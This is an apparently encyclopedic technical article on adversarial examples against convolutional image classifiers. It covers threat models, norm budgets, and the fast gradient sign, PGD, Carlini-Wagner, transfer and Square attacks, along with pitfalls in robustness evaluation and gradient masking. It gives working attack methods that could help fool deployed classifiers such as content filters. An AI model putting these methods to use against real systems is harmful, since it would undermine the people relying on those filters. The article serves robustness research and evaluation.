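# Adversarial examples and the real-world robustness of convolutional image classifiers

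## Convolutional networks, benchmark scores and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". For most of the 2010s, the best image classifiers were convolutional networks, which are neural networks that apply the same small learned filters at every position of the image. They came to make very few mistakes on the standard collections of test photographs. But in 2013, researchers reported that they could make a network mislabel a photograph it had classified correctly by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Many convolutional networks also lose accuracy on new, unaltered photographs, and ordinary test scores do not measure either weakness.

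Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, according to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford University lecture slides (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025). Transformers, a different kind of network, have since taken over much of the field. Convolutional networks are still widely used, however, and much of the research on adversarial images concerns them.

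### From pixel values to class scores

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In the usual 8-bit format, each number runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white), as Birchfield explains in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue, so a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Researchers generally divide these numbers by 255, so that brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the smallest step the file can record is 1/255.

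Li and colleagues work through an example with an image of this size. A filter is a small block of weights, 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 in their example, plus one constant. The network lays the filter over a 5 × 5 patch of the image, multiplies each of the 75 values in the patch by the matching weight, and adds up the products and the constant. The sum tends to be large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The network then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation with the same weights. A filter 5 pixels wide fits into 28 positions along a side of 32, so one filter yields a 28 × 28 grid of results, called an activation map. Six filters yield six maps, and the next layer's filters run over all six just as the earlier ones ran over the three colours.

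Reusing the weights greatly reduces how many numbers a layer has to learn. Ten filters of this kind have 760 learnable numbers in total, and if a border of zeros around the image keeps the maps at full size, the filters produce 10,240 outputs. A layer with a separate weight for every pairing of input and output would need more than 31 million weights to produce that many outputs.

Two operations go between the convolutions. One, called ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Without a step like this, the layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, however many there were. The other, pooling, divides each map into blocks of 2 × 2 and keeps only the largest value in each, which halves the width and height and makes the result less sensitive to small shifts of the image. Each convolution also widens the region of the original image on which a single number depends. A filter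 5 pixels wide adds 4 pixels to the width of this region, and pooling makes later convolutions widen it faster. After training, filters in the first layer typically detect edges and colour contrasts, while deeper layers tend to respond to larger structures, such as eyes or letters.

At the end come one or more fully connected layers, which take weighted sums of all the numbers that remain. The last of them gives one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. A formula called softmax turns the scores s into positive numbers that add up to 1:

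p(class k) = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

These numbers are rescaled scores. People often read them as the network's confidence, but the formula doesn't guarantee that answers given with 97% confidence will be right 97% of the time.

### Loss, gradient and training

Training requires a loss, which measures how wrong the network is on an image whose true label is known. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. This loss is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

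From raw pixels to class scores, the whole network amounts to a single differentiable function, as Stanford's *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, the notes for the same course, point out. One can therefore calculate how much the loss would rise or fall if any one weight moved a little. The list of all these rates of change is the gradient, and a procedure called backpropagation computes it by applying the chain rule of calculus from the last layer back to the first. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

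new weight = old weight − (step size) × (rate of change of the loss with that weight)

The program does this for one small batch of training images after another, usually going through the whole set many times.

The same calculation can run one stage further back, to the image, and give the rate at which the loss changes with each of the 3,072 pixel values. These rates show which values to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss fastest. Whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, an attacker can keep the weights fixed and adjust the image to raise the loss. Most attacks in the research literature start from this approach.

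### CIFAR-10, ImageNet and what a test score measures

Most of the numbers in this field come from two collections of labelled photographs. The smaller is CIFAR-10. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Networks train on 50,000 of them and are tested on the other 10,000, which were drawn at random, 1,000 from each class. An early convolutional network got 18% of the test images wrong, or 11% when it also trained on altered copies of the training images. Experiments on such small images take little compute, which matters when an attack has to process every test image many times.

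ImageNet is far larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that became the standard test. It has 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels private. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers voted on whether each one showed the intended object. The organisers then checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels.

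Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images for which the trained network's label matches the recorded one. On ImageNet, top-1 accuracy counts an answer as correct only if the highest-scoring class is the true label. Top-5 accuracy accepts an answer if the true label is among the five highest-scoring classes (*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, 2025). This looser rule is reasonable for photographs that may show several objects but have only one label.

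Progress by this measure was very fast. According to Birchfield, the top-5 error of each year's winning entry fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017. Russakovsky and colleagues had put human error at 5.1%, and *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a convolutional network at 4.94%, to its authors' knowledge the first to beat the human figure. The human figure came from a trained annotator who labelled 1,500 images and whose mistakes were largely confusing similar classes or not knowing that a class was on the list. The comparison therefore partly tests specialist knowledge, such as the ability to identify dog breeds. The 2015 paper cautioned that its result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general.

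The way the test images were chosen also limits what such scores can mean. In CIFAR-10 they are a random draw from the same collection as the training images. For ImageNet, the organisers gathered extra photographs by the same method they had used for the training set, and divided them at random into validation and test images. A test score is therefore a good estimate of accuracy on further images from the same source. With 10,000 test images and a score near 95%, the sampling error is only about 0.2 percentage points. The estimate does not carry over to images from a different camera, country or decade. A difference between the images a network was trained on and those it classifies in use is called distribution shift. The estimate also does not carry over to images that somebody has picked or altered because the network gets them wrong, since a random draw would hardly ever produce one.

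### Measuring the size of a change

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". A full definition requires that someone has changed the input on purpose to make the network misclassify it, and that a person would still give it the original label. Because a computer cannot easily check what label a person would give, researchers usually limit the size of the change instead. For example, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) requires the distance between the original and altered images to be very small.

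That limit is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access. The largest change allowed is called the budget, written ε.

To say whether a change fits the budget one needs a single number for its size, and two such measures, called norms, are in common use. If δ_i is the change to pixel value i, then

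ℓ∞ norm = the largest |δ_i|

ℓ2 norm = √(δ_1² + δ_2² + … + δ_n²)

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change. They can rank the same changes quite differently, as some arithmetic for a CIFAR-10 image shows, with brightness running from 0 to 1:

| Change to the image | Values altered | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by one brightness step (1/255) | 3,072 | 0.004 | 0.22 |
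| Every value by eight steps (8/255) | 3,072 | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| One value from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A 5 × 5 patch from black to white | 75 | 1 | 8.66 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a faint change to every pixel but not a single bright dot, which an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 does allow. The ℓ2 length of a uniform change grows with the number of pixels. Changing every value by 8/255 in an ImageNet photograph scaled to 224 × 224 gives an ℓ2 length of about 12.2, so an ℓ2 budget is hard to interpret without the image size.

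The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 lets each pixel value change by up to 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the brightness range. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, uses this budget for its main list and tests classifiers with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Much smaller changes can alter the output of an undefended network. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, gave to a photograph by altering pixel values by the smallest step of an 8-bit file. They argued that it makes no sense for a classifier to respond to differences that small, because the format discards anything finer.

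The choice of 8/255 as the budget is open to dispute. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that simple algorithms could detect AutoAttack's changes at this budget almost every time, and concluded that such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. This is a strong objection for systems that run a detector, but it doesn't address attackers who also try to evade the detector. A norm is also only a rough measure of how noticeable a change is to people. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change thousands of values by large amounts, and hardly anyone would notice.

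Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after a stated attack under a fixed threat model. An image that the network already gets wrong counts as a failure, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same test images. Comparing robust accuracies requires knowing the attack and budget used for each. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a single step along the signs of the gradient. The network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images, a robust accuracy of under 13%, and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The budget was about a fifth of a standard deviation of the pixel values, which they had rescaled beforehand, so the result does not translate directly into brightness steps.

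### The discovery of 2013

People had been deceiving simpler classifiers for years. By 2004 researchers had described how spammers could get past filters by adding innocent words to their messages, and in 2012 and 2013 Battista Biggio and others demonstrated gradient-based attacks on several kinds of learned classifier. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) drew attention to image networks and introduced the term "adversarial examples".

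They took an image, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change, measured by its ℓ2 length, that would make the network return that label while keeping every pixel value within the permitted range. Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network, so they approximated the solution with a general-purpose optimisation routine that minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label.

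The search succeeded on very different networks: AlexNet, the convolutional network that had won the ImageNet competition in 2012; QuocNet, a large network trained on images from YouTube; and several small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The altered photographs published for AlexNet looked the same as the originals, but AlexNet labelled every one "ostrich".

Szegedy and colleagues found evidence that a network's weak spots are not just accidents of the particular images it was trained on. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a separate network on each. Adversarial examples made for one network caused an error rate of 5.9% on the other, against 2.4% for random noise. Enlarging the adversarial changes raised the error rate to 43%. The tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool another is now called transfer. It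 matters in practice because an attacker without access to a network may be able to prepare the attack on a substitute.

In 2013, the evidence that adversarial examples transfer between networks was narrower than the evidence that networks are fragile. The transfer experiments used only small, non-convolutional networks for classifying handwritten digits. When the changes to the images were kept at their original size, the second network still classified about 94% of the images correctly. But the changes had a much larger effect than random noise, which established that the networks shared some weak spots.

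### With an attacker and without one

Anyone who wants to rely on a convolutional network outside its test set has to consider how it performs against an attacker. This is a worst-case test, so the network fails on an image if any change within the attacker's budget produces a wrong label, even if a vast number of other changes are harmless. The result depends on the threat model and on how hard someone has searched for such a change.

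The user also needs to know how well the network classifies unfamiliar images when nobody is trying to deceive it. This means measuring average accuracy on images from a different source, without searching for changes that cause errors. RobustBench lists a network trained only on unaltered images that has 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy falls by 21 points, to 73.46%, on images degraded by artificial corruptions such as noise and blur.

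Good accuracy on corrupted images does not guarantee good accuracy under attack, or the reverse. The same site lists a larger network, published in 2020 and trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255. It scores 91.10% on clean images, 81.84% on corrupted ones and about 66% under attack. It does better than the ordinary network on corrupted images and worse on clean ones, but the comparison is loose because the two networks differ in size and training data. The use determines which of the three figures matters most. A network that sorts specimens inside a closed laboratory may never face an attacker, but the laboratory may well buy a new microscope that changes how the images look. A filter for banned pictures on a public website has to cope with both unfamiliar images and people trying to get past it.

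## Attacking the network: what may be changed, and how the worst change is found

To test a network against an attacker, one fixes the threat model and then searches for the worst change it permits. Finding a change that causes a wrong label proves that the network fails on that image, but a poor search may miss such a change even when one exists. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore treat any robustness figure from an attack as an upper bound, and warn that a weak attack can make the bound useless.

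### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

Most research uses an ℓ∞ budget, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to a small fixed amount. This budget is easy to enforce because each value has its own permitted range, independent of the others. It also has the most published results for comparison. It suits attackers who submit a file, such as an upload to a website, and can set each pixel exactly, but it poorly suits those who have to put an object in front of a camera.

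The opposite choice is to let the attacker change a few pixels by any amount. Carlini and Wagner describe the ℓ0 distance, which counts the pixels that differ. Altered pixels that lie side by side form a visible patch. Patches are worth testing because many attackers don't need to hide their changes. Passers-by may take a printed patch for an ordinary sticker, even though it can cause a classifier to mislabel a camera's image.

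A small rotation or shift exceeds any tight norm budget, yet the picture still shows the same thing. Rotated images also occur without an attacker, whenever someone tilts the camera. The search is simple because a rotation combined with a shift has only three settings, an angle and two distances. Eleven values of each give 1,331 images, few enough to try them all. A threat model can also combine rotations and shifts with norm-bounded changes. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) trained digit classifiers against an adversary that rotated and shifted each image slightly, then added a change within an ℓ∞ budget.

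The attacker's knowledge of the network can matter as much as the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, then attacked it in several ways with the same budget of 8/255. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 50.0% under a white-box attack. When they used the same attack to create images against a separately trained copy, the original network classified 64.2% of them correctly. When the copy was trained without adversarial examples, accuracy was 86.0%, close to that on clean images.

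A black-box test is the realistic choice for a service that keeps its weights private and limits how often users can query it. A white-box test is the natural choice when the weights are public, and the safer choice when they are secret, because they may leak. Carlini and Wagner add that full access is a reasonable assumption because an attacker who can only send images to a network can train a substitute on its outputs and attack the substitute.

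The threat model should also state the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a label chosen beforehand. Robust accuracy normally counts any wrong label as a failure, even if the classifier only confuses two of ImageNet's 120 dog breeds, which few users would mind. A targeted test is more relevant to someone worried that a classifier might mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

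### Small changes that alter the true label

Researchers who use a norm budget assume that every image within it still shows the same thing. Tramèr and colleagues tested that assumption by reversing the usual attack. They looked for small changes that would make people give a different label while the network kept the original one.

Researchers altered handwritten digits from MNIST to make people read them as different digits. For each test digit, their program took training images of other digits, rotated and shifted them slightly, found the closest match, and used the differences to guide the alteration. Changing only 20 pixels turned one "3" into a "5". Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of the people gave it the same new label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale, 21 of 100 images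 succeeded, and 37 did with a budget of 0.4. One of the researchers, altering digits by hand in an image editor, succeeded with 88% at the larger budget.

The examples also exposed a gap in a mathematical guarantee. One defended network came with a proof that it would give the recorded label on at least 87% of MNIST test images after any change of up to 0.4. It kept the original label on 96 of the 100 images the program had altered, but for many of those images that label was no longer right. The network agreed with the people on only 63% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it covers changes large enough to turn one digit into another.

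Training a network to withstand larger changes made this problem worse. On the images whose label people had changed at a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 never did.

It is less clear how far this applies to photographs. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and a budget of 0.4 is 102 brightness steps out of 255, compared with the usual 8 for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and another case in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. The usual 8/255 is about a third of the first figure and half of the second, so it is probably too small to change what most photographs appear to show, though not by a huge margin.

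Tramèr and colleagues give an ImageNet example for the ℓ2 norm. Replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple took a change of length 19, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A network whose label stays the same under every change of that length will therefore mislabel the pineapple. A better measure of distance would help, but they also proved that a distance which always puts same-label images closer than other-label images is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to label any image by its nearest labelled neighbour. In practice, testers keep the norm and choose a small budget, and they would do well to look at a sample of the altered images.

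### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, follows from one approximation. Let g_i be the rate at which the loss L changes with pixel value i. For a small change δ, the loss is roughly

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + … + g_nδ_n

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while no δ_i exceeds ε in size. Each term depends on one pixel value only, so the attacker can settle them one at a time. Where g_i is positive, the best choice is δ_i = +ε, and where it is negative, δ_i = −ε. Hence

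x_adv = x + ε · sign(g)

and the loss rises by about ε(|g_1| + … + |g_n|). The whole attack takes one gradient calculation. Under an ℓ2 budget the same reasoning gives a change in the direction of g itself, scaled to length ε.

A linear classifier shows why such a small change can flip a label. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs, as for a CIFAR-10 image, that every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and that a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". An image scores +0.5. With ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.0314, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one (assuming that none is too close to black or white to move that far). Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.00031, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 0.96. The score falls to −0.46, so the label changes to "dog". An ε of 5/255 would also have been enough.

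If the same values move by the same amount but with random signs, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical total is √3,072 × 0.00031 ≈ 0.017. The score stays between about 0.48 and 0.52. To flip the label, the random change would have to be about 29 times its typical size, which in practice never happens. The aligned effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random effect grows only with the square root of that number. The ratio of the two is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 × 224-pixel photograph.

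Goodfellow and colleagues offered this arithmetic as an explanation of why networks in general are fragile. They also demonstrated it on a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. The method finds the worst change exactly for a two-class linear model, and with ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate to 99%.

In a deep network, the gradient describes the loss only near the starting image, so a single long step can miss the worst change. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that this one-step method caused top-1 errors on about 63–69% of ImageNet images for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness steps, so a sixteenfold larger budget barely helped the attacker.

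Kurakin and colleagues then found stronger evidence against relying on one-step attacks. They trained an ImageNet network on one-step adversarial examples, and its accuracy under a one-step attack with a budget of 8 was 74.5%, close to its clean accuracy. An attack that took small steps towards the same kind of wrong label reduced it to 3.0%. Some networks trained this way did better on attacked images than on clean ones, an effect they called "label leaking". Their explanation is that a one-step change computed from the true label is so predictable that the network learns to infer the label from it.

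### Projected gradient descent

The usual remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, and its update rule is

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(g(x_t)) )

Here α is the step size, g(x_t) is the gradient of the loss at the current image, and Π stands for projection, which brings the image back to the nearest point that the budget allows. The procedure for an ℓ∞ budget runs as follows:

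1. Add a random amount between −ε and +ε to every pixel value of the original image x. This gives the random start.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
3. Move each value by α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project: set any value that has left the range from x_i − ε to x_i + ε to the nearer end of that range, and do the same for values below black or above white.
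5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from a new random point, several times over, and count the image as a failure for the network if any run produces a wrong label.

The table shows one step and its projection for three pixel values on the 0-to-255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2.

| Original value | Permitted range | Before the step | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
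| 120 | 112 to 128 | 127 | 129 | 128 |
| 120 | 112 to 128 | 121 | 119 | 119 |
| 3 | 0 to 11 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

With an ℓ2 budget, projection shrinks the whole change instead. If the change has length 1.0 and the budget is 0.5, the program halves every entry.

The table gives the settings of Mądry and colleagues, who used 7 steps when training their CIFAR-10 network. With steps of 2 brightness levels, a pixel that starts in the middle of the permitted range can reach either edge in four steps. A pixel that starts at one edge must cross 16 levels to reach the other, but 7 steps cover only 14. Longer attacks found more errors. The network's accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20.

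Restarts help too. On their MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps, 90.4% after 20 such runs, and 89.3% after 20 runs of 100 steps. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) likewise notes that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially against networks trained to be robust. However, 20 restarts multiply the computation by 20. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, found that attacks without restarts explore too little and depend heavily on the step size. They varied the step size at random within a single run and got better results than ordinary PGD with no extra computation.

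Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. For each of several images, they had run PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at widely separated images, but the final loss was nearly the same every time, with no outliers. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. However, the 100,000-start experiment tested how well PGD raises one particular loss, which is only a proxy for misclassification.

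### The Carlini and Wagner attack

PGD tests whether a given budget is enough to change the label. Carlini and Wagner looked instead, as Szegedy and colleagues had, for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label t. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

Z_i is the score of class i before softmax. The first part of f is the margin by which the target class trails the leading class. If "cat" scores 6, "dog" 4 and "truck" 1, and the target is "dog", the margin is 2, and it reaches zero when the two tie. With κ = 0, f stops falling at the tie. With a larger κ, f keeps falling until the target class leads by κ, which requires a bigger change to the image but gives an example that is more likely to fool other networks.

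The constant c sets the balance between a small change and a wrong label. The program tries different values to find the smallest c that still produces the wrong label, since this usually gives close to the smallest change. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, so the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and adjusts w, which can take any value. In their comparison of methods, Carlini and Wagner allowed 20 trials of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradient calculations for one image, although most runs had nearly converged after 1,000 steps. With this precision, they changed the labels that Inception v3, a convolutional network, gave to ImageNet images by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

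The attack uses the margin instead of the usual loss, cross-entropy, because the margin finds smaller changes. In a comparison of seven versions of f on MNIST with randomly chosen target classes, the average ℓ2 change was 3.47 with the margin and 4.35 with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy depends on the probabilities after softmax. Near the original image, the target class has a probability close to zero that hardly responds to small changes, and the average gradient there was about one millionth, compared with about one half at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough to get the search moving is therefore far too large later on, when the size of the change no longer has much influence on the search.

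Cross-entropy can fail for a different reason in a fixed-budget attack such as PGD, which does not have to balance two terms. Suppose a network's designer multiplies all its scores by 100. Every label stays the same, but a lead of 2 points becomes a lead of 200. The other classes' probabilities shrink to around 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for an ordinary 32-bit number, so the computer stores zero. The gradient also becomes exactly zero, and the attack makes no progress. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, describes this failure and proposes a loss that divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change this loss, so it avoids the failure.

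The choice of loss doesn't always matter. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 30 steps of PGD with the Carlini and Wagner loss left 46.8% accuracy, against 45.8% for 20 steps with cross-entropy. The differences are larger on newer networks. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (April 2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked a set of defended convolutional networks with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and varied only the loss. At 8/255, one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 70.28% with cross-entropy, 68.23% with the rescaled margin, and 67.29% when the margin was aimed at several wrong classes in turn. On a CIFAR-100 network, accuracy was 44.06% with cross-entropy and 38.81% with the margin aimed at several classes, so using cross-entropy alone would have overstated that network's robustness by more than five points.

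Aiming at several classes took about seven times as long as a single untargeted run. Al-Najjar and Jelasity got nearly the same effect in less time by starting with cross-entropy, which gives strong gradients at first, and then switching to the margin. With a further refinement, their attack reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 67.44% in 275 seconds, compared with 1,938 seconds for the targeted attack.

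### Transfer from a substitute network

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, sort black-box attacks by whether the attacker can see the scores for each class, only the final label, or neither. An attacker who sees neither runs a white-box attack on a substitute model and relies on the resulting adversarial examples transferring to the target.

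Wang and colleagues compared over a hundred such methods. For most of them, the substitute was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the budget was 16/255. The targets included three other convolutional networks and four transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The table gives the share of 1,000 ImageNet-style images that each network misclassified under each of four attacks.

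| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | Other convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (fast gradient sign) | 49.2% | 32.8–54.6% | 11.9–19.4% |
| Ten small steps | 99.6% | 17.7–36.5% | 7.5–15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 37.4–57.9% | 14.5–28.1% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.6–98.8% | 90.6–97.1% |

Ten plain steps beat a single step on ResNet-50, the substitute, but did worse on every other network. Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2016. Wang and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, in which the extra steps exploit peculiarities of the substitute that other networks don't share. Momentum, which adds each new gradient to a running total of the earlier ones, reduces the problem. OPS goes much further, computing gradients on many transformed and randomly disturbed versions of the image so that the final change has to work under all of them.

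Transformers look fairly safe from adversarial examples made on a convolutional network with the plain attack, but very little of that safety remains against the strongest one. A low transfer rate in an older paper may therefore be due more to a weak attack than to a robust target. The perturbation budget here was large, though, at twice the usual CIFAR-10 figure and equal to the one that made a network classify a cat as a shower curtain. Adversarial examples also transfer from transformers to convolutional networks, and one attack that used a transformer as the substitute fooled the four convolutional networks on 77–91% of images.

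Other recent results lie between these extremes. *NAT* (2025) describes an attack built on VGG16, an older convolutional network, and tests it on 41 ImageNet networks. The attack fooled seven transformers on an average of 25.0% of images with one attempt per image and 53.5% with 40 attempts. In medical imaging, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports transfer rates of 91.1–93.4% for transformers and 72–82.4% for convolutional networks, so transformers are not always harder to fool. *Vision Transformers* (2025) found that patches designed against a convolutional object detector also misled transformer classifiers. It did not compare them with random patches, so some of the effect may come from covering part of the picture.

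Forcing a particular wrong label on an unseen network is harder than causing any error. OPS, the most successful untargeted method in the benchmark, produced the chosen label on only 20–27% of images for the other convolutional networks and 13–34% for the transformers. L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine, succeeded on 79–89% for the convolutional networks and 42–94% for the transformers.

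### Repeated queries

If the network returns its scores, an attacker needs neither gradients nor a substitute network, and can instead try changes and keep those that help. One such method, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour channel of a stripe shifted by +ε or −ε at random. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε from the original image, and sends the result to the network. If the margin between the scores of the true class and the highest-scoring other class has shrunk, it keeps the change. Otherwise it discards the change and tries another. The squares start at about 5% of the image's area, or 50 × 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, and shrink as the search continues.

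Squares suit convolutional networks because a filter's output can change most when the altered region covers all of the filter's inputs, and for a given number of pixels, a square contains the most filter positions. A 5 × 5 square contains nine positions of a 3 × 3 filter, while a 1 × 25 strip contains none. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05, or nearly 13/255. Scattering the altered pixels at random and giving each its own sign took 401 queries per image on average. Squares with one sign per colour channel took 73, with a median of 11, and the attack succeeded on every image the network had classified correctly. On a version of VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the opening stripes alone were usually enough.

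Because these attacks need so few queries, limiting queries is a weak protection for an ordinary network. Withholding the scores should help more, since the attacker then learns only whether the label has changed, but attacks exist for that case too.

Square Attack is also useful to an attacker who has the network's weights, because it can succeed when gradients are misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network with ℓ2 changes of up to 2.5, a type of change it had not been trained on. PGD with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

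### Settings that make an attack too weak

An attack can look thorough and still miss most of the errors it should find. These are common reasons:

- The attack takes a single step, as in the test that Kurakin and colleagues' network passed so easily.
- The steps cannot cover the distance. Ten steps of 0.5/255 move a pixel value by at most 5/255, so an attack that starts from the original image never uses the full budget of 8/255. Very large steps fail differently, because each value jumps from one end of its range to the other.
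- There is one run and no random start. A few restarts cost little on a small sample of images and will show whether more are worthwhile.
- The only loss is cross-entropy. A margin-based loss is a cheap second check, and targeting several wrong classes in turn is a slower but stronger one.
- A targeted attack aims at one unlikely class. The network may resist "truck" for a picture of a cat and still give way to "dog".
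- The budget is in the wrong units. Many programs rescale pixel values before the first layer, often by dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.25. A budget of 8/255 applied after that division is really only 2/255.
- The program never checks the saved image. Rounding to whole brightness levels can undo a very small change, so Carlini and Wagner rounded first and counted successes afterwards. Where rounding had spoiled an attack, they could repair it by adjusting one pixel value at a time.
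- The tester has the weights but attacks only through a substitute. With an ordinary network as the substitute, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network would have looked almost immune.

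## Checking that the measured robustness is real

When an attack fails to make the network mislabel an image, the network may be robust there, or the search may have been poor. A search can fail because it took too few steps or used a badly chosen loss. It can also fail because the defence has made the gradient useless to PGD and most other white-box attacks, which rely on it to choose their steps. A fragile network then looks robust, even though changes that would fool it lie well within the budget. Researchers call this gradient masking.

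### Gradient masking in a one-pixel classifier

Suppose an image has one pixel, with value 120, and the attacker may change it by up to 8 brightness levels. The correct class's score exceeds its rival's by 3 − 0.5d, where d is the change in the pixel's value. The slope is −0.5 everywhere, so a gradient attack raises the pixel's value. At d = 8 the difference is −1, so the classifier picks the rival class.

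Now the designer adds a step that rounds the pixel down to a multiple of 4 before classification.

| Pixel value | Lead without rounding | Lead with rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3 | 3 |
| 122 | 2 | 3 |
| 124 | 1 | 1 |
| 126 | 0 | 1 |
| 128 | −1 | −1 |

With rounding, the correct label's lead over the wrong one becomes a step function of the pixel value. The gradient that the software computes is zero on every step, so PGD never changes the pixel, even though a value of 128 still produces the wrong label, as it did without rounding.

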